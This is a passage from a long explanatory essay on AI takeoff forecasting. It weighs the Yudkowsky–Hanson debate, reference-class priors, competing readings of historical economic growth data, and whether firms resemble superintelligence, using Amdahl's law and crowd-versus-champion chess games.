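Yudkowsky also argued in 2008 that, because of AI, the future "contains a feedback loop that the past does not". He compared this to a bond that pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the interest will have received $30 after three years, and the total grows in a straight line, while an owner who buys more bonds with the interest gets exponential growth. Science already works like the second case, because knowledge helps people find more knowledge. But nobody has yet been able to use that knowledge to redesign the brains doing the work.

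### The first replicator

Yudkowsky's most extreme example of a broken trend is the origin of life. In his account, nothing much happened for nine billion years after the Big Bang. Stars that burned longer or brighter did not pass on their advantages to other stars. Then a molecule, or perhaps a ring of chemicals that each helped form the next, began to copy itself. Some copies contained errors, and a few errors made better copiers, which spread and produced errors of their own. All the copies together probably weighed far less than a mountain, so someone tracking the mass of everything on Earth would have seen no change when evolution began.

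No earlier trend would have predicted this. Yudkowsky thinks that only detailed reasoning about causes could have predicted it, and he doubts he would have succeeded himself. He might have expected the replicator to reach the walls of its tidal pool and stop. Hanson agreed with everything important in the story, adding only that life had probably begun before the Earth existed.

The example shows that a trend can miss the most important event in history, but not how often this happens. Yudkowsky picked the replicator because it succeeded, and countless other chemical novelties led nowhere. The replicator's takeoff was also very slow, so even a complete break with the past can take a long time to play out. Yudkowsky remarks that replacing all the early replicators with a few modern cells or a single roundworm would have moved life forward by billions of years, roughly the time evolution took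 to produce them.

### A direction without a date

Yudkowsky accepts outside views for jobs that closely resemble earlier ones, such as this year's Christmas shopping. He also accepts exact calculation where engineers understand every part, as they do for the path of a moon rocket. For something as new as self-improving AI, he recommends a "weak inside view", in which the forecaster reasons about causes but draws only loose conclusions, and does so only when the arguments strongly favor one side. This method can support a claim that progress should speed up at some point, but not that the doubling time will halve or that the speedup will happen by 2030.

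The Chicago pile shows how much a good theory can improve a forecast. Each time the physicists pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out another six inches, the neutron count rose and then leveled off. Enrico Fermi, who understood what the neutrons were doing, then ordered the rod out another twelve inches and correctly predicted that the count would keep climbing. Anyone extrapolating from the earlier counts would have expected it to level off again. But Yudkowsky concedes that nobody understands thinking well enough to make this kind of prediction about AI.

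Predicting only that growth will accelerate doesn't narrow down the speed of takeoff much. World growth of 6% a year would be an acceleration, and so would an AI becoming superintelligent over a weekend. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky went further and argued that AI self-improvement would almost certainly either stall or explode. He thought a gradual takeoff would require the difficulty of further improvements to rise at almost exactly the right rate, which he compared to flying through a keyhole. But that argument depends on the size of the feedback, and he says a weak inside view can't supply quantities of that kind. His argument about changed causes is therefore a better reason to expect acceleration than to expect a takeoff in weeks.

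The method also has little track record. Yudkowsky asked in 2008 how this kind of reasoning had done when it conflicted with a trend, and he had trouble thinking of a case. Fermi's prediction may be one, but it relied on a theory far more exact than any theory of intelligence.

### Hanson's hammer

Hanson replied that every comparison leaves out some details, and that the right ones to leave out depend on the question. Someone who wants to know how hard a hammer hits needs to know its length, the mass of its head and how much it recoils. Someone who wants to hang it on a wall as decoration needs to know its texture and colors, and for that purpose a hammer may be usefully similar to a mask. In the same way, AI can differ from farming and industry in many respects and still resemble them in the ones that determine growth.

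In Hanson's terms, Yudkowsky was predicting a sudden increase in growth caused by a wider feedback loop. Economists had spent decades developing concepts for such processes, and thousands of researchers had tested them. Yudkowsky instead relied on his own concepts, such as "optimization power", which few others had adopted or tried on other problems. Hanson thought it was far too easy to invent theories about the distant future. He wanted people to test such theories first on familiar things, where mistakes would show.

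Yudkowsky objected that Hanson drew his conclusions about the hammer from its own properties, not from the class it belonged to. Hanson had said that volume and mass determine how hard a hammer is to carry in a tool kit. But a thin pin ten feet long has little of either, and anyone who imagines carrying it can see that it would be very awkward. Yudkowsky also thought that using the same word, "singularity", for human brains, farming, industry and AI came close to assuming the conclusion.

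The economists' tests all took place in economies where people did the research, so they are less reassuring than they sound. But economists can do more than extrapolate past trends. The models of Jones and Tonetti and of Davidson estimate how growth would change as machines took over human tasks. This is close to what Yudkowsky himself proposed in 2013. He wanted a single causal model that would fit the records of chips, chess programs, human evolution and economic growth together, so that each record could rule out some theories of AI.

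The two men still disagreed about what to put in such a model. Hanson's model included software copies of human minds, which increase the number of workers. Yudkowsky expected much larger gains from minds that were faster, bigger or better designed, so he thought Hanson's estimates were bound to be too low. Hanson answered that he could leave a factor out of a model without thinking it negligible, since every model leaves something out.

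Hanson was not very confident in his own extrapolation either. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if his series of growth modes did not continue, Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half.

### Chollet and the self-improving civilization

In 2017, the deep-learning researcher François Chollet made a different case against an intelligence explosion. In passages that MIRI quotes, he argues that civilization is already a self-improving system, because people's ability to solve problems depends mostly on shared tools and knowledge, which they have used for thousands of years to make better tools and find more knowledge. He sees similar loops in robots that make robots, in empires whose conquests pay for larger armies, and in investments. In his view such loops always meet bottlenecks, so progress is linear or levels off. For example, he thinks physics advanced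 about as much from 1950 to 2000 as it had in the previous fifty years. He also points out that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world.

Yudkowsky replied that feedback loops can differ enormously in speed, as the ones in an atomic bomb and an investment account do. He thought that growth in world output plainly refuted the claim that self-improving systems make only linear progress. But output measures production, and Chollet was mainly talking about problem-solving and science. Yudkowsky broadly agreed with him about recent science. He blamed badly run institutions, and he noted that every new scientist has to learn from scratch what an AI could copy. Another explanation is Jones's view that ideas are getting harder to find, which would slow down AI researchers too.

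The exchange about geniuses is more one-sided. Human brains all have nearly the same design, and Einstein's was not a hundred times larger than average or ten thousand times faster. Differences between people therefore show little about what a very different mind could do, just as the limits of the cleverest chimpanzee did not show that humans could never walk on the Moon.

Yudkowsky also cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days without studying any human games and far surpassed the best human players. People had built up their knowledge of Go over many generations, so a group with a large store of shared knowledge can still be overtaken. But as with AlphaZero's chess, each practice game took almost no time, so the example is less informative about research that has to wait for experiments.

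Chollet and Hanson both compared AI with earlier feedback loops, but because they chose different loops, Chollet predicted roughly linear progress and Hanson predicted an economy that might double every few weeks.

### The reference class problem

Any event belongs to many classes, and each class can give a different probability. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference class problem. This problem was already the main point of dispute between Yudkowsky and Hanson three years before their long debate. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) wrote to Hanson that nothing in the past was similar enough to AI to support an outside view of when it would arrive. He argued that the method works when the class is obvious and someone has already collected the results, as with attempts to write a school curriculum.

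Hanson suggested a class anyway, made up of predictions of events that the forecasters called unprecedented. One could count how many came true and how long they took. Yudkowsky answered that Hanson must have chosen this class with a good idea of what he would find. He could as easily have picked predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. No one had a list of predictions of unprecedented events, so whoever compiled one would have to decide what counted, and would probably remember the cases that suited their argument.

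By 2013 Yudkowsky could cite three people who had each chosen a different "obvious" reference class for AI. Kurzweil used Moore's law, Hanson used earlier economic transitions, and an online commenter used beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had a success rate of 0%. Yudkowsky called such disputes "reference class tennis". He suggested that an outside view becomes unreliable when the new case differs from the old ones more than they differ from one another. Farming and industry differ greatly in what people produce, so AI might not differ from them any more than that. But people did the research in both earlier cases, so having AI do it would probably be a larger change.

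This objection raises problems for Yudkowsky too. He admits that people can also disagree about which causal model is obviously right, but he thinks they can then check the proposed causes against evidence. He also concedes that "I don't know, so you can't know either" is a suspicious way to argue.

Some of the confusion comes from the term itself. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, complained that people in the effective altruism community were using "outside view" for many different things, and he recommended dropping the term and naming the method instead. Someone might be extending a trend, drawing an analogy, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias or reacting to how strange a claim sounds. These methods can all be useful, but the experiments and project records that established the outside view's reputation mostly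 tested reference classes of very similar cases.

In Kokotajlo's terms, few of the arguments about takeoff are reference class forecasts. Roodman extrapolates a trend, and the argument about firms is an analogy. Hanson's forecast of the next growth mode has elements of both and is based on only a handful of transitions. So the case for using reference classes on rail projects gives little reason to trust any of these arguments.

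### How the class sets the number

Even people who agree on the relevant events can get very different priors from them. Suppose the question is when the next great acceleration in growth will begin, and the relevant events are the two accelerations that came with farming and industry. Two in 10,000 years gives a rate of 0.02% a year.

A forecaster could instead count doublings of output. In Hanson's table of growth modes, output has doubled roughly 26 times since hunting began. Two accelerations in 26 doublings is a rate of about 8% per doubling. If output now doubles every 20 years, that is about 0.4% a year, twenty times the first figure.

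| Period | Chance, counting years | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 50% | Chance, counting doublings | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | 0.02% | 5,000 | 0.4% | 250 |
| Next 10 years | 0.2% | 500 | 4% | 24 |
| Next 100 years | 2% | 50 | 33% | 2 |

Suppose both forecasters now see evidence that would be 24 times as likely if an acceleration were coming in the next decade. The one who counted doublings reaches 50%, while the one who counted years is still below 5%. They agree about history and the new evidence, and differ only in how they measured the time between events.

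The estimated rate of accelerations also depends on the starting point. The 26 doublings go back two million years, and two accelerations in that time give a rate of 0.0001% a year, 200 times lower than the figure for the past 10,000 years. The starting point matters much less when we count doublings instead of years. Roodman's series, which begins in 10,000 BC, contains about 15.5 doublings, so the rate is 13% per doubling instead of 8%.

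This stability is one reason to prefer doublings. Another is Kremer's theory that a larger population has more ideas, which suggests that accelerations depend on how much the economy has grown rather than how many years have passed. But because this theory is about causes, a forecaster who relies on it is using an inside view to choose the reference class.

The record since 1870 gave an even higher prior, 6% for the next decade. This is partly because it also counts slowdowns, but mainly because the record is short and Laplace's rule adds an imaginary change to it. A forecaster can therefore get a higher prior from a record with no accelerations than from one with two.

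These figures are based on a count of past accelerations, which measures how often accelerations begin, not how quickly the next one will proceed. Farming and industry both took centuries to spread, so none of the figures is a probability of a fast takeoff. The evidence used to raise the prior has to come mostly from AI itself, because the prior already counts the past accelerations.

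## Which growth curve the historical data support

Counting past accelerations makes sense only if they were separate events. If growth rose smoothly as the economy got bigger, there is nothing to count, and if it jumped only with industrialization, there is one event instead of two. Researchers interpret the same record in at least four ways, with different implications for the future.

| Reading of the record | Another acceleration | How sudden it would be |
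|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic growth: the growth rate rises with the size of the economy | Expected if the old feedback loop resumes | Gradual, with each doubling somewhat shorter than the last |
| Growth modes: farming and industry each brought a new, roughly constant rate | Likely at some point, but the date is very uncertain | Sudden, with perhaps a few years of warning |
| One industrial acceleration: growth was slow and irregular until industry removed some barrier | No forecast, since there is no series to extend | Unknown |
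| Additive growth: productivity rises by a fixed amount each year, and the amount occasionally increases | Growth rates drift toward zero until the next increase | A jump in growth that then fades |

### What anyone knows about growth before 1500

The figures behind the hyperbolic curve are least reliable before 1500, where they matter most. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel wrote that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. Roodman's essay for Open Philanthropy quotes a remark from a widely used set of population figures: "we haven’t just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Estimates of early output have the same weakness, because they rest mostly on population figures.

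Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, showed how much depends on the uncertain estimate of world population in AD 1. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, and had grown at that rate for the previous 10,000 years too, it would have multiplied 13,000-fold by AD 1. Roodman's starting population of four million would then have reached an absurd 52 billion, so growth must have sped up at some point. But if the AD 1 estimate is too low, and population only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives 100-fold growth and 400 million people. That is much less absurd, and the evidence for an early acceleration mostly disappears. Christiano provisionally accepted that the data for AD 1 to 1500 are too poor to use.

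Garfinkel also looked at newer archaeological data, in which the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period serves as a rough guide to population. These data often show isolated bursts of growth instead of a steady acceleration, so he considered them weakly in tension with the hyperbolic curve. However, he thought there was about a one-in-three chance that they are useless for this question. Christiano trusted them less, because a change in how people lived could affect what they left behind even if the population stayed the same.

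England has much better records. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) uses wages and population to estimate its productivity from 1250 to 1870. When land is fixed and methods do not improve, adding workers leaves less land for each of them and lowers wages. The plagues after 1300 halved England's population, and wages rose substantially. As the population recovered, wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If productivity had grown between those dates, the same number of workers would have earned more.

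"When Did Growth Begin?" estimates that productivity in England did not grow before 1600, then grew by 2% a decade until 1800 and by 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860. This looks more like a series of steps than a smooth curve, but it doesn't refute Kremer. His figures imply such slow growth between 1200 and 1500 that it falls within the estimates' margin of error, and even the best premodern data are too imprecise to distinguish very slow growth from none. England was also a small part of the world.

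### Whether B is above zero

Garfinkel mainly tested whether the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy, which would mean that B, the exponent in the hyperbolic equation, equals 1. Roodman replied that the important question is whether B is greater than zero. Any positive value makes growth accelerate, and his own estimate was only 0.55. Rejecting B = 1 would count against Kremer's version of the equation but would not show that growth had been steady. Garfinkel called this a completely valid criticism.

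Garfinkel had also estimated the exponent from population figures up to 1700, and found a range of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. That range excludes Kremer's estimate of 1.22. It includes both zero, which means steady exponential growth, and 0.5, which means the growth rate rises by 41% with every doubling of population. The figures are therefore about equally consistent with no acceleration and with substantial acceleration. Garfinkel put little weight on the result because the data are poor.

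He stopped at 1700 because everyone agrees that the growth rate rose after that. A curve fitted to the whole record will have a positive B even if the growth rate was constant for ten thousand years and then jumped once. Roodman's estimate is therefore strong evidence against constant growth throughout history, but much weaker evidence against a single jump.

Roodman ran a test more relevant to jumps. He fitted his model to output up to 1700 and simulated the years to 1820 many times. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. He repeated this for later dates, adding the new data each time, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile of the simulations. Since 1990, output has been unusually low by the same comparison four times in a row. If the model were right, high and low results would be scattered at random. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century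 growth broke with the past, and he told Garfinkel that accelerations "may be best seen as episodic".

### The case for a single industrial jump

Garfinkel leans toward the view that industrialization changed how growth worked, and he thinks most prominent economic historians agree. One reason is that the Industrial Revolution was so local. China had around 30 times as many people as Britain and was similarly advanced, but historians typically find that it made negligible technological progress in the same period. That is hard to explain if growth depends mainly on the number of people who can have ideas. Barriers to growth can clearly matter more than population. For example, South Korea's growth rate may have been about ten times North Korea's for much of its history.

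Energy may have been one such barrier. Before industry, people got nearly all their energy from plants, which they ate, fed to animals or burned. The historian Robert Allen argues that expanding trade raised English wages, which made labor-saving machines worth inventing, and that England had plenty of cheap coal to run them. The resulting growth then paid for more invention.

Christiano objected that a long list of causes does not explain a jump unless they all changed at about the same time, because the combined effect of many independent causes is likely to be gradual. Garfinkel replied that the causes do seem to have changed within the same few centuries, and that some changes may have set off others. But he admitted that such explanations are never entirely satisfying, and he did not think a single jump was necessarily much more plausible than noisy hyperbolic growth.

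If the historical record contains only one jump in growth, forecasters have little to extrapolate from. Industrialization may have permanently removed a barrier to growth, and AI may or may not remove another. If the record contains two jumps, Garfinkel thinks the probability of at least one more is above 50%, but that estimate doesn't indicate when it would happen.

### Erdil's growth phases

In a 2022 essay for a Metaculus contest on AI progress, Ege Erdil estimated when the industrial growth phase might end. Hanson's figures give about 8.9 doublings of output during the hunting phase and 7.5 during farming, and Erdil counted roughly 10 so far in the industrial phase. He assumed that a phase is equally likely to end during any doubling, however long it has already lasted. He had only two completed phases from which to estimate that chance, and he got about a 14% probability that the industrial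 phase ends within the next two doublings, or roughly 40 years, with a median of around seven doublings, or 140 years. Another standard assumption, which allows for some very long phases, gave later dates.

Reaching even odds of a transition within two doublings would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 6. Erdil thought that AI progress in 2022 was much weaker evidence than this. But a ratio of 6 is fairly modest, and AI has advanced a great deal since then.

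Erdil also estimated how much warning people would get before a transition. The switch to farming took around 1,000 years, when output was doubling roughly every 100,000 years, and the switch to industry took around 200 years, when output was doubling about every 1,000. Neither was visible until less than half a doubling time beforehand. Output now doubles every 20 years, so the equivalent warning would be less than a decade. Ordinary growth today is therefore weak evidence against a transition later this century.

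One critic questioned in an online discussion whether these phases were real. Hanson's model of three smoothly joined curves has eight free parameters, which are numbers the researcher can adjust to fit the data. A model with more free parameters will usually fit the past better even if it describes the causes no better. It should also start with a lower prior, because its probability is spread over many more possible curves. Erdil suggested that a version with five parameters would be enough. The critic also pointed out that simulations of Roodman's model, which has no built-in phases, can look about as jumpy as real history. This makes the shape of the graph alone weaker evidence for phases.

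The critic then cited estimates that British output grew by about 0.6% a year from 1476 to 1781 and by about 2% a year from then until the early 1900s. At 0.6%, output doubles every 116 years, compared with more than 1,000 years in other farming societies. It was unclear whether Britain in 1476 belonged to the farming phase or the industrial one. Erdil had thought the transition began in the first half of the seventeenth century and ended around 1815, partly because British income per person rose sharply from the mid-seventeenth century. He now saw that the English Civil War might have distorted those figures, since total output showed no such turn. He agreed that the estimates favored a smoother curve and said the picture was less clear than he had thought.

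He may have conceded too much, because England's population was still recovering from the plagues for much of the period after 1476, which raised total output without any improvement in methods. Bouscasse and colleagues found that productivity was flat until 1600, which suggests that the 0.6% average combines this recovery with productivity growth that started later. Both sets of estimates still count against a sudden change around 1800, because growth was clearly under way by the seventeenth century. On this evidence, even the industrial "jump" took about two centuries in England, where it started.

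### The slowdown since about 1960

All the accelerating curves fit recent decades poorly. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that, over the long run, each doubling of the economy raised its growth rate by between 41% and 68%, which corresponds to a B of 0.5 to 0.75. Extending the 1300–1950 trend would have predicted infinite output in the late twentieth century. Instead, growth stopped accelerating and then slowed.

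Income per person in Britain kept accelerating for longer. In one series it rose from £2,300 in 1800 to £4,900 in 1900 and £24,400 in 2000, so its growth rate about doubled from the first century to the second. Erdil's critic estimated that a hyperbolic model would have predicted a fourfold increase. Erdil gave a 20% chance that growth has not slowed since 1960, because it is hard to measure inflation when the goods people buy keep changing.

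The usual explanation is that richer families had fewer children, which broke Kremer's loop. But the curve would have failed soon even if families had stayed large, because the loop depends on human births, which limit its speed. AI Impacts notes that a population could not double much faster than every 10 to 20 years without radical changes in fertility. The world was approaching that limit by the 1960s.

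Machines that can do people's work would not have that limit. If the demographic account is right, the slowdown is a poor guide to growth after AI can replace human researchers. But if growth slowed because useful ideas were running out, extra researchers would help much less.

The timing fits the demographic account, but one slowdown cannot confirm it. Erdil objected that population explains only a small part of past differences in growth. Industry started in Britain and the Netherlands, even though France and Spain had more people, and China and India had far more. He expected AI to bring another phase of faster growth, which would last for some number of doublings and then run into diminishing returns.

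### Productivity that grows in a straight line

Another explanation for the slowdown is that productivity never grew exponentially. Philippon (2022) argues in *Additive Growth* that it rises by a roughly constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. Marginal Revolution's *Additive Growth* (2022) quotes his summary: "New ideas add to our stock of knowledge; they do not multiply it."

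The measure he uses is total factor productivity, the part of output that more workers and equipment do not explain. If A is productivity now, the two models predict its level τ years later as follows:

exponential: A × e^(gτ)

additive: A + b × τ

If US productivity had been 1 in 1947 and had risen by 0.025 a year since, it would have grown by 2.5% in the first year. After 40 years it would have doubled to 2, so the same gain would have been 1.25%, and after 60 years it would have been 1%. This matches the actual slowdown closely. On this view, economists who looked for something that went wrong after the postwar boom were mistaken to expect a constant percentage.

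In February 2026, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon formally tested the additive and exponential models against each other in *Is Growth Additive?*, using US data from 1890 to 2022. (This Jones is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve, not Charles Jones of Stanford.) For each year, they used only the data up to that point to forecast productivity ten years later with both models, then checked which model had given the actual result a higher probability. They started with a 90% probability on the exponential model and updated it slowly so that a few lucky forecasts could not decide the outcome. The probability of the additive model stayed near its initial 10% until about the 1970s, then rose to nearly 100%. The additive model's mean squared error was less than half that of the exponential model.

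The additive model also outperformed the exponential model in almost all of the 23 countries in the main dataset. Taiwan's growth was perhaps the most strikingly linear, even during its economic "miracle", while the results for China were ambiguous. Professional forecasters' predictions for the United States were also closer to the additive model, although economics textbooks assume exponential growth.

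A single straight line does not fit long periods, as The Roots of Progress points out, so Philippon allows its slope to change. He dates the breaks to about 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones and colleagues set US productivity at 1 in 1890 and estimate that the yearly gain rose from about 0.02 before the 1930s to about 0.07 by 1950. Neither of their models predicted this, and both sets of forecasts for the 1950s were far too low. They also found that no one could have told the two models apart using the 1909 to 1949 data from Robert Solow's classic 1957 study. A break makes a straight line look curved, and distinguishing the two took decades of further data.

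If AI caused a break as large as the one in the 1930s, the yearly gain would be about 3.5 times as big. Productivity growth would rise from about 1% to 3.5% a year and then start to fall again. That would be a major economic change, but far from explosive growth. However, the model doesn't limit the size of a break or predict when the next one will come. The additive pattern is therefore more useful for forecasting an economy in which people still do the research than one in which AI has taken it over.

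It doesn't rule out a feedback loop either. Jones and colleagues relate their result to a standard equation for the growth of ideas, in which L is the number of researchers:

dA/dt = L × A^φ

Their results suggest that φ is close to zero, so existing knowledge makes new discoveries neither easier nor harder. With a fixed number of researchers, productivity rises in a straight line. If AI let the number of researchers grow in proportion to A, the same equation would give exponential growth, and if the number grew with the square of A, growth would be hyperbolic. But research effort has increased greatly since the 1930s, while the yearly gain in productivity has stayed about the same. Jones and colleagues say their model does not explain this.

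Marginal Revolution cautions that the additive model fits productivity better than it fits GDP. When productivity rises, firms invest in more equipment, so income per person curves upward even when productivity does not. Philippon still expects the percentage growth rate of income per person to approach zero eventually.

### From world output to a single AI project

Growth over the past two centuries has been far faster than in any earlier period, so a constant rate cannot describe the whole of history. The acceleration associated with industry took centuries. But the data before 1500 are too poor to show whether the growth rate had been rising smoothly all along, and better statistical methods can't fix that.

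Whether past growth was smooth or came in jumps may also matter less than the length of the debate suggests. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* argues that explosive growth this century would be plausible either way, although the case is somewhat weaker if past growth came in separate modes. The argument that AI could restart the loop comes mainly from economic models, and the ancient data only add support. Christiano likewise said that Garfinkel's critique did not change his conclusion. He had only ever drawn a "maybe, maybe not" from history, which he still considered an important correction for people who assume the future will resemble the recent past.

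None of the four curves can show how quickly a single AI project might improve. The first two points in Roodman's series are 5,000 years apart, and even the last two are nine years apart. A change would fall between two points whether it took six months or five years.

World output figures also hide rapid change in small parts of the economy. The economic historian Anton Howes noted in the discussion of Garfinkel's post that an astonishing advance in manufacturing in 1300 might have had a negligible effect on total output, because most of the economy was farming. Christiano, like Hanson, suggested that apparent jumps in world growth may start in a small group that has already been growing quickly for some time.

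Suppose that AI systems produce 0.1% of world output, that their output doubles every year, and that everything else grows by 3% a year. For the first three years, AI adds less than half a percentage point a year to world growth, which could easily be mistaken for an ordinary boom. After seven years, it makes up nearly a tenth of the economy and adds about nine points a year, even though the AI sector has grown at the same rate throughout. As with Hanson's growth modes, the total does not depend on how many companies share it.

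## Whether firms resemble superintelligence in the ways that matter

A firm is much closer in size to an AI project than the world economy is, so the history of firms could be informative where world output is not. But the comparison works only if firms resemble AI in whatever would drive an intelligence explosion. Suppose a difference between them explains why no firm has grown explosively even though an AI would. Then c, the chance that the cause of an AI explosion would also apply to firms, is close to zero, and the history of firms is almost no evidence about AI. Other differences lower c somewhat, which weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it.

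### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence combines many lesser minds and is best at work that splits into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice can't, much as people can do things other animals can't. According to *Superintelligence 5*, an online summary of Bostrom's chapter, each form could eventually lead to the others, so they differ more in what they can do directly than in what they could ultimately achieve.

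Firms come closest to the collective form of superintelligence. AISafety.info's examples of what firms can do include designing every part of a smartphone and selling coffee in thousands of places at once. But Bostrom reserves the term "collective superintelligence" for systems much more powerful than any existing group of people, so firms don't meet even this definition.

Small groups tend to think better than individuals. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* surveys some of the experiments. In 1932, groups of four solved reasoning problems much more often than people working alone, partly because members caught one another's mistakes. In a 1938 study, groups were better than individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them. The benefit of adding people also varied by task. Averaging more people's guesses of an object's weight kept improving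 accuracy, but groups of four did no better than pairs at Twenty Questions.

These experiments support the premise that organizations can outperform individuals. They provide less evidence about how large that advantage can become, because all the groups were far smaller than a large company.

### A firm's best idea has to occur to someone

In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Yudkowsky imagines a company the size of Microsoft trying to play Go in 2010. It could let its strongest player choose the moves, but it would probably not play much better than that person, so it would lose to the world champion. By contrast, Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because thousands of people can work on separate parts. Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go, and that companies are often strategically dumber than their chief executives.

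A company could also ask everyone for an idea and use the best one. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, used a simple simulation to show that the gains from this shrink quickly as more people contribute. Suppose people's ideas score 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, so that about two thirds of them score between 90 and 110. The best of 10 independent ideas would score about 115 on average, the best of 100 about 125, the best of 1,000 about 132, and the best of a million about 149. A single mind whose ordinary ideas scored 150 would do about as well as a million people.

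The model overstates what firms can do in two ways. First, people with similar training tend to have similar ideas, so a thousand employees do not produce a thousand independent ones. Second, someone has to recognize the best idea. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a very strong move against the champion Lee Sedol that a commentator took for a mistake. A committee of human experts would probably have rejected the move if an employee had suggested it.

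Both problems appeared in a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and "the World". More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries voted on each of the World's moves, with about a day to think about each. Four teenage experts recommended moves. One of them, 15-year-old Irina Krush, gathered ideas from the online forum into a growing record of moves and refutations. The voters chose her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, and wrote that he had never put so much effort into a game.

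Later computer analysis showed that the World could still have drawn after its 50th move. On the 54th, one of the other experts, Étienne Bacrot, recommended a move that would have kept the draw, but the voters chose the losing move that Krush recommended.

Similar games have had mixed results. Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 players in 2024, according to Paul in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*. The following year, 143,000 players, helped by five coaches, drew with Magnus Carlsen. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that 35% of voters chose a fifth move that would have lost a piece, and the better move won by only 700 votes.

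These crowds were not much like firms, since they consisted mostly of amateurs and a beginner's vote counted as much as a master's. Kasparov also admitted to reading his opponents' forum during the game. A well-run company would have done better, but it probably could not have played far above the level of its best player without a chess computer.

The quality objection is a good reason to deny that firms are superintelligent in general, but it only weakens the inference about takeoff, because an AI at the start of a takeoff would also have ideas only about as good as a human expert's. Anyone who expects such an AI to improve explosively has to name some other advantage that starts the process. Quality could matter more later, if each generation of AI had ideas that no person could have had.

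### More staff do not make anyone think faster

A large company can answer a million customers in the time one person takes to answer a few dozen, but it can't make a single decision much faster than its employees can think. *Superintelligence 5* uses the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target store. An employee can react immediately, but the company reacts no faster than one person would. Any extra intelligence it applies to the problem went into planning months or years earlier, when it hired guards and wrote procedures.

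Amdahl's law, from computer science, gives the limit on what extra workers can do. If a share p of a task can be split among n workers and the rest has to happen in sequence, then:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Suppose a research project would take one person 100 days. Other people could share 80 days of the work, but the remaining 20 days consist of steps that each depend on the one before.

| Who does the project | Days needed | Speed-up |
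|---|---|---|
| One person | 100 | 1 |
| 4 people | 40 | 2.5 |
| 20 people | 24 | 4.2 |
| Unlimited people | 20 | 5 |
| One mind that works ten times as fast | 10 | 10 |
| Unlimited minds that work ten times as fast | 2 | 50 |

By Amdahl's law, if 20% of a project's work must be done in sequence, hiring more people can't make the project more than five times as fast. A real company would do worse, because the formula leaves out the time people spend explaining things to one another. A faster mind shortens every step, including those that must be done in sequence.

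The last two rows hold only if all the work is thinking. Suppose that five of the 20 sequential days are spent waiting for an experiment that nobody can hurry. An unlimited number of minds working ten times as fast would then need 6.5 days instead of 2. Even infinitely fast minds would need 5, so the speed-up could never exceed a factor of 20. The same limit applies to Yudkowsky's guess about researchers who think a thousand times as fast.

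People who think firms are a good comparison can reply that companies already use computers for many sequential steps. An engineer no longer spends weeks on a calculation that takes a computer a second. But when computers speed up one step, the remaining human steps take up more of the total time. If computers had already removed everything except 20 days of human judgment, hiring more people would not shorten those 20 days.

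The history of firms is not evidence against versions of the explosion argument that rely on faster thinking, because no company has ever had staff who could think ten times as fast as its competitors' staff. This speed objection does not show that such an explosion would occur, which depends on how much of the time in AI research is spent thinking and how much is spent waiting.

### Firms can't redesign their employees' brains

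In Good's argument, the designer gets better with each round of improvement. But when a company reorganizes its departments or buys better software, the people who plan the next improvement still have much the same brains. Yudkowsky points out that most of the basic algorithms running a company are in its employees' heads, where the company can't change them. It can add rules and procedures, but he thinks these tend to bog it down in bureaucracy.

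He also doubts that firms try very hard, which would undermine the premise that they use their abilities to improve themselves. He points out that very few companies have set up internal prediction markets, where employees bet on questions such as whether a product will ship on time. This may be because the results often embarrass overconfident managers. But prediction markets are a narrow measure of effort. Companies spend heavily on training, software and research, which may also be attempts to improve.

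Muehlhauser told Benthall that an AI could be the size of a warehouse, whereas the brains in an organization have to fit inside skulls. The best reply is that a firm includes its computers. In *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, Benthall answered that many organizations already do some of their thinking in warehouses full of computers, which they can improve.

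This reply has become stronger as companies have given more intellectual work to machines, but it also makes the past failure of firms to have an intelligence explosion a poor guide to whether future firms will. For most of the history of firms, computers stored records and did calculations while people did the research. A company whose computers can do research differs from older firms in the respect that matters to Good's argument. If an AI company's models began to improve themselves explosively, the firm would be having an intelligence explosion by Benthall's definition.

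The objection therefore rules out older firms as a test of Good's loop, because they never completed it. Whether AI completes the loop strongly enough to cause an intelligence explosion depends on how much AI research speeds up as the AIs doing it improve, and we cannot learn that from companies run by people.

### Good practices spread slowly

Large differences in productivity persist even between firms that make the same things, though one might expect firms to copy each other's better ways of working. The economist Chad Syverson found that within narrowly defined American industries, a factory at the 90th percentile of productivity made almost twice as much from the same labor, equipment and materials as one at the 10th percentile. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found ratios of more than five to one in China and India.

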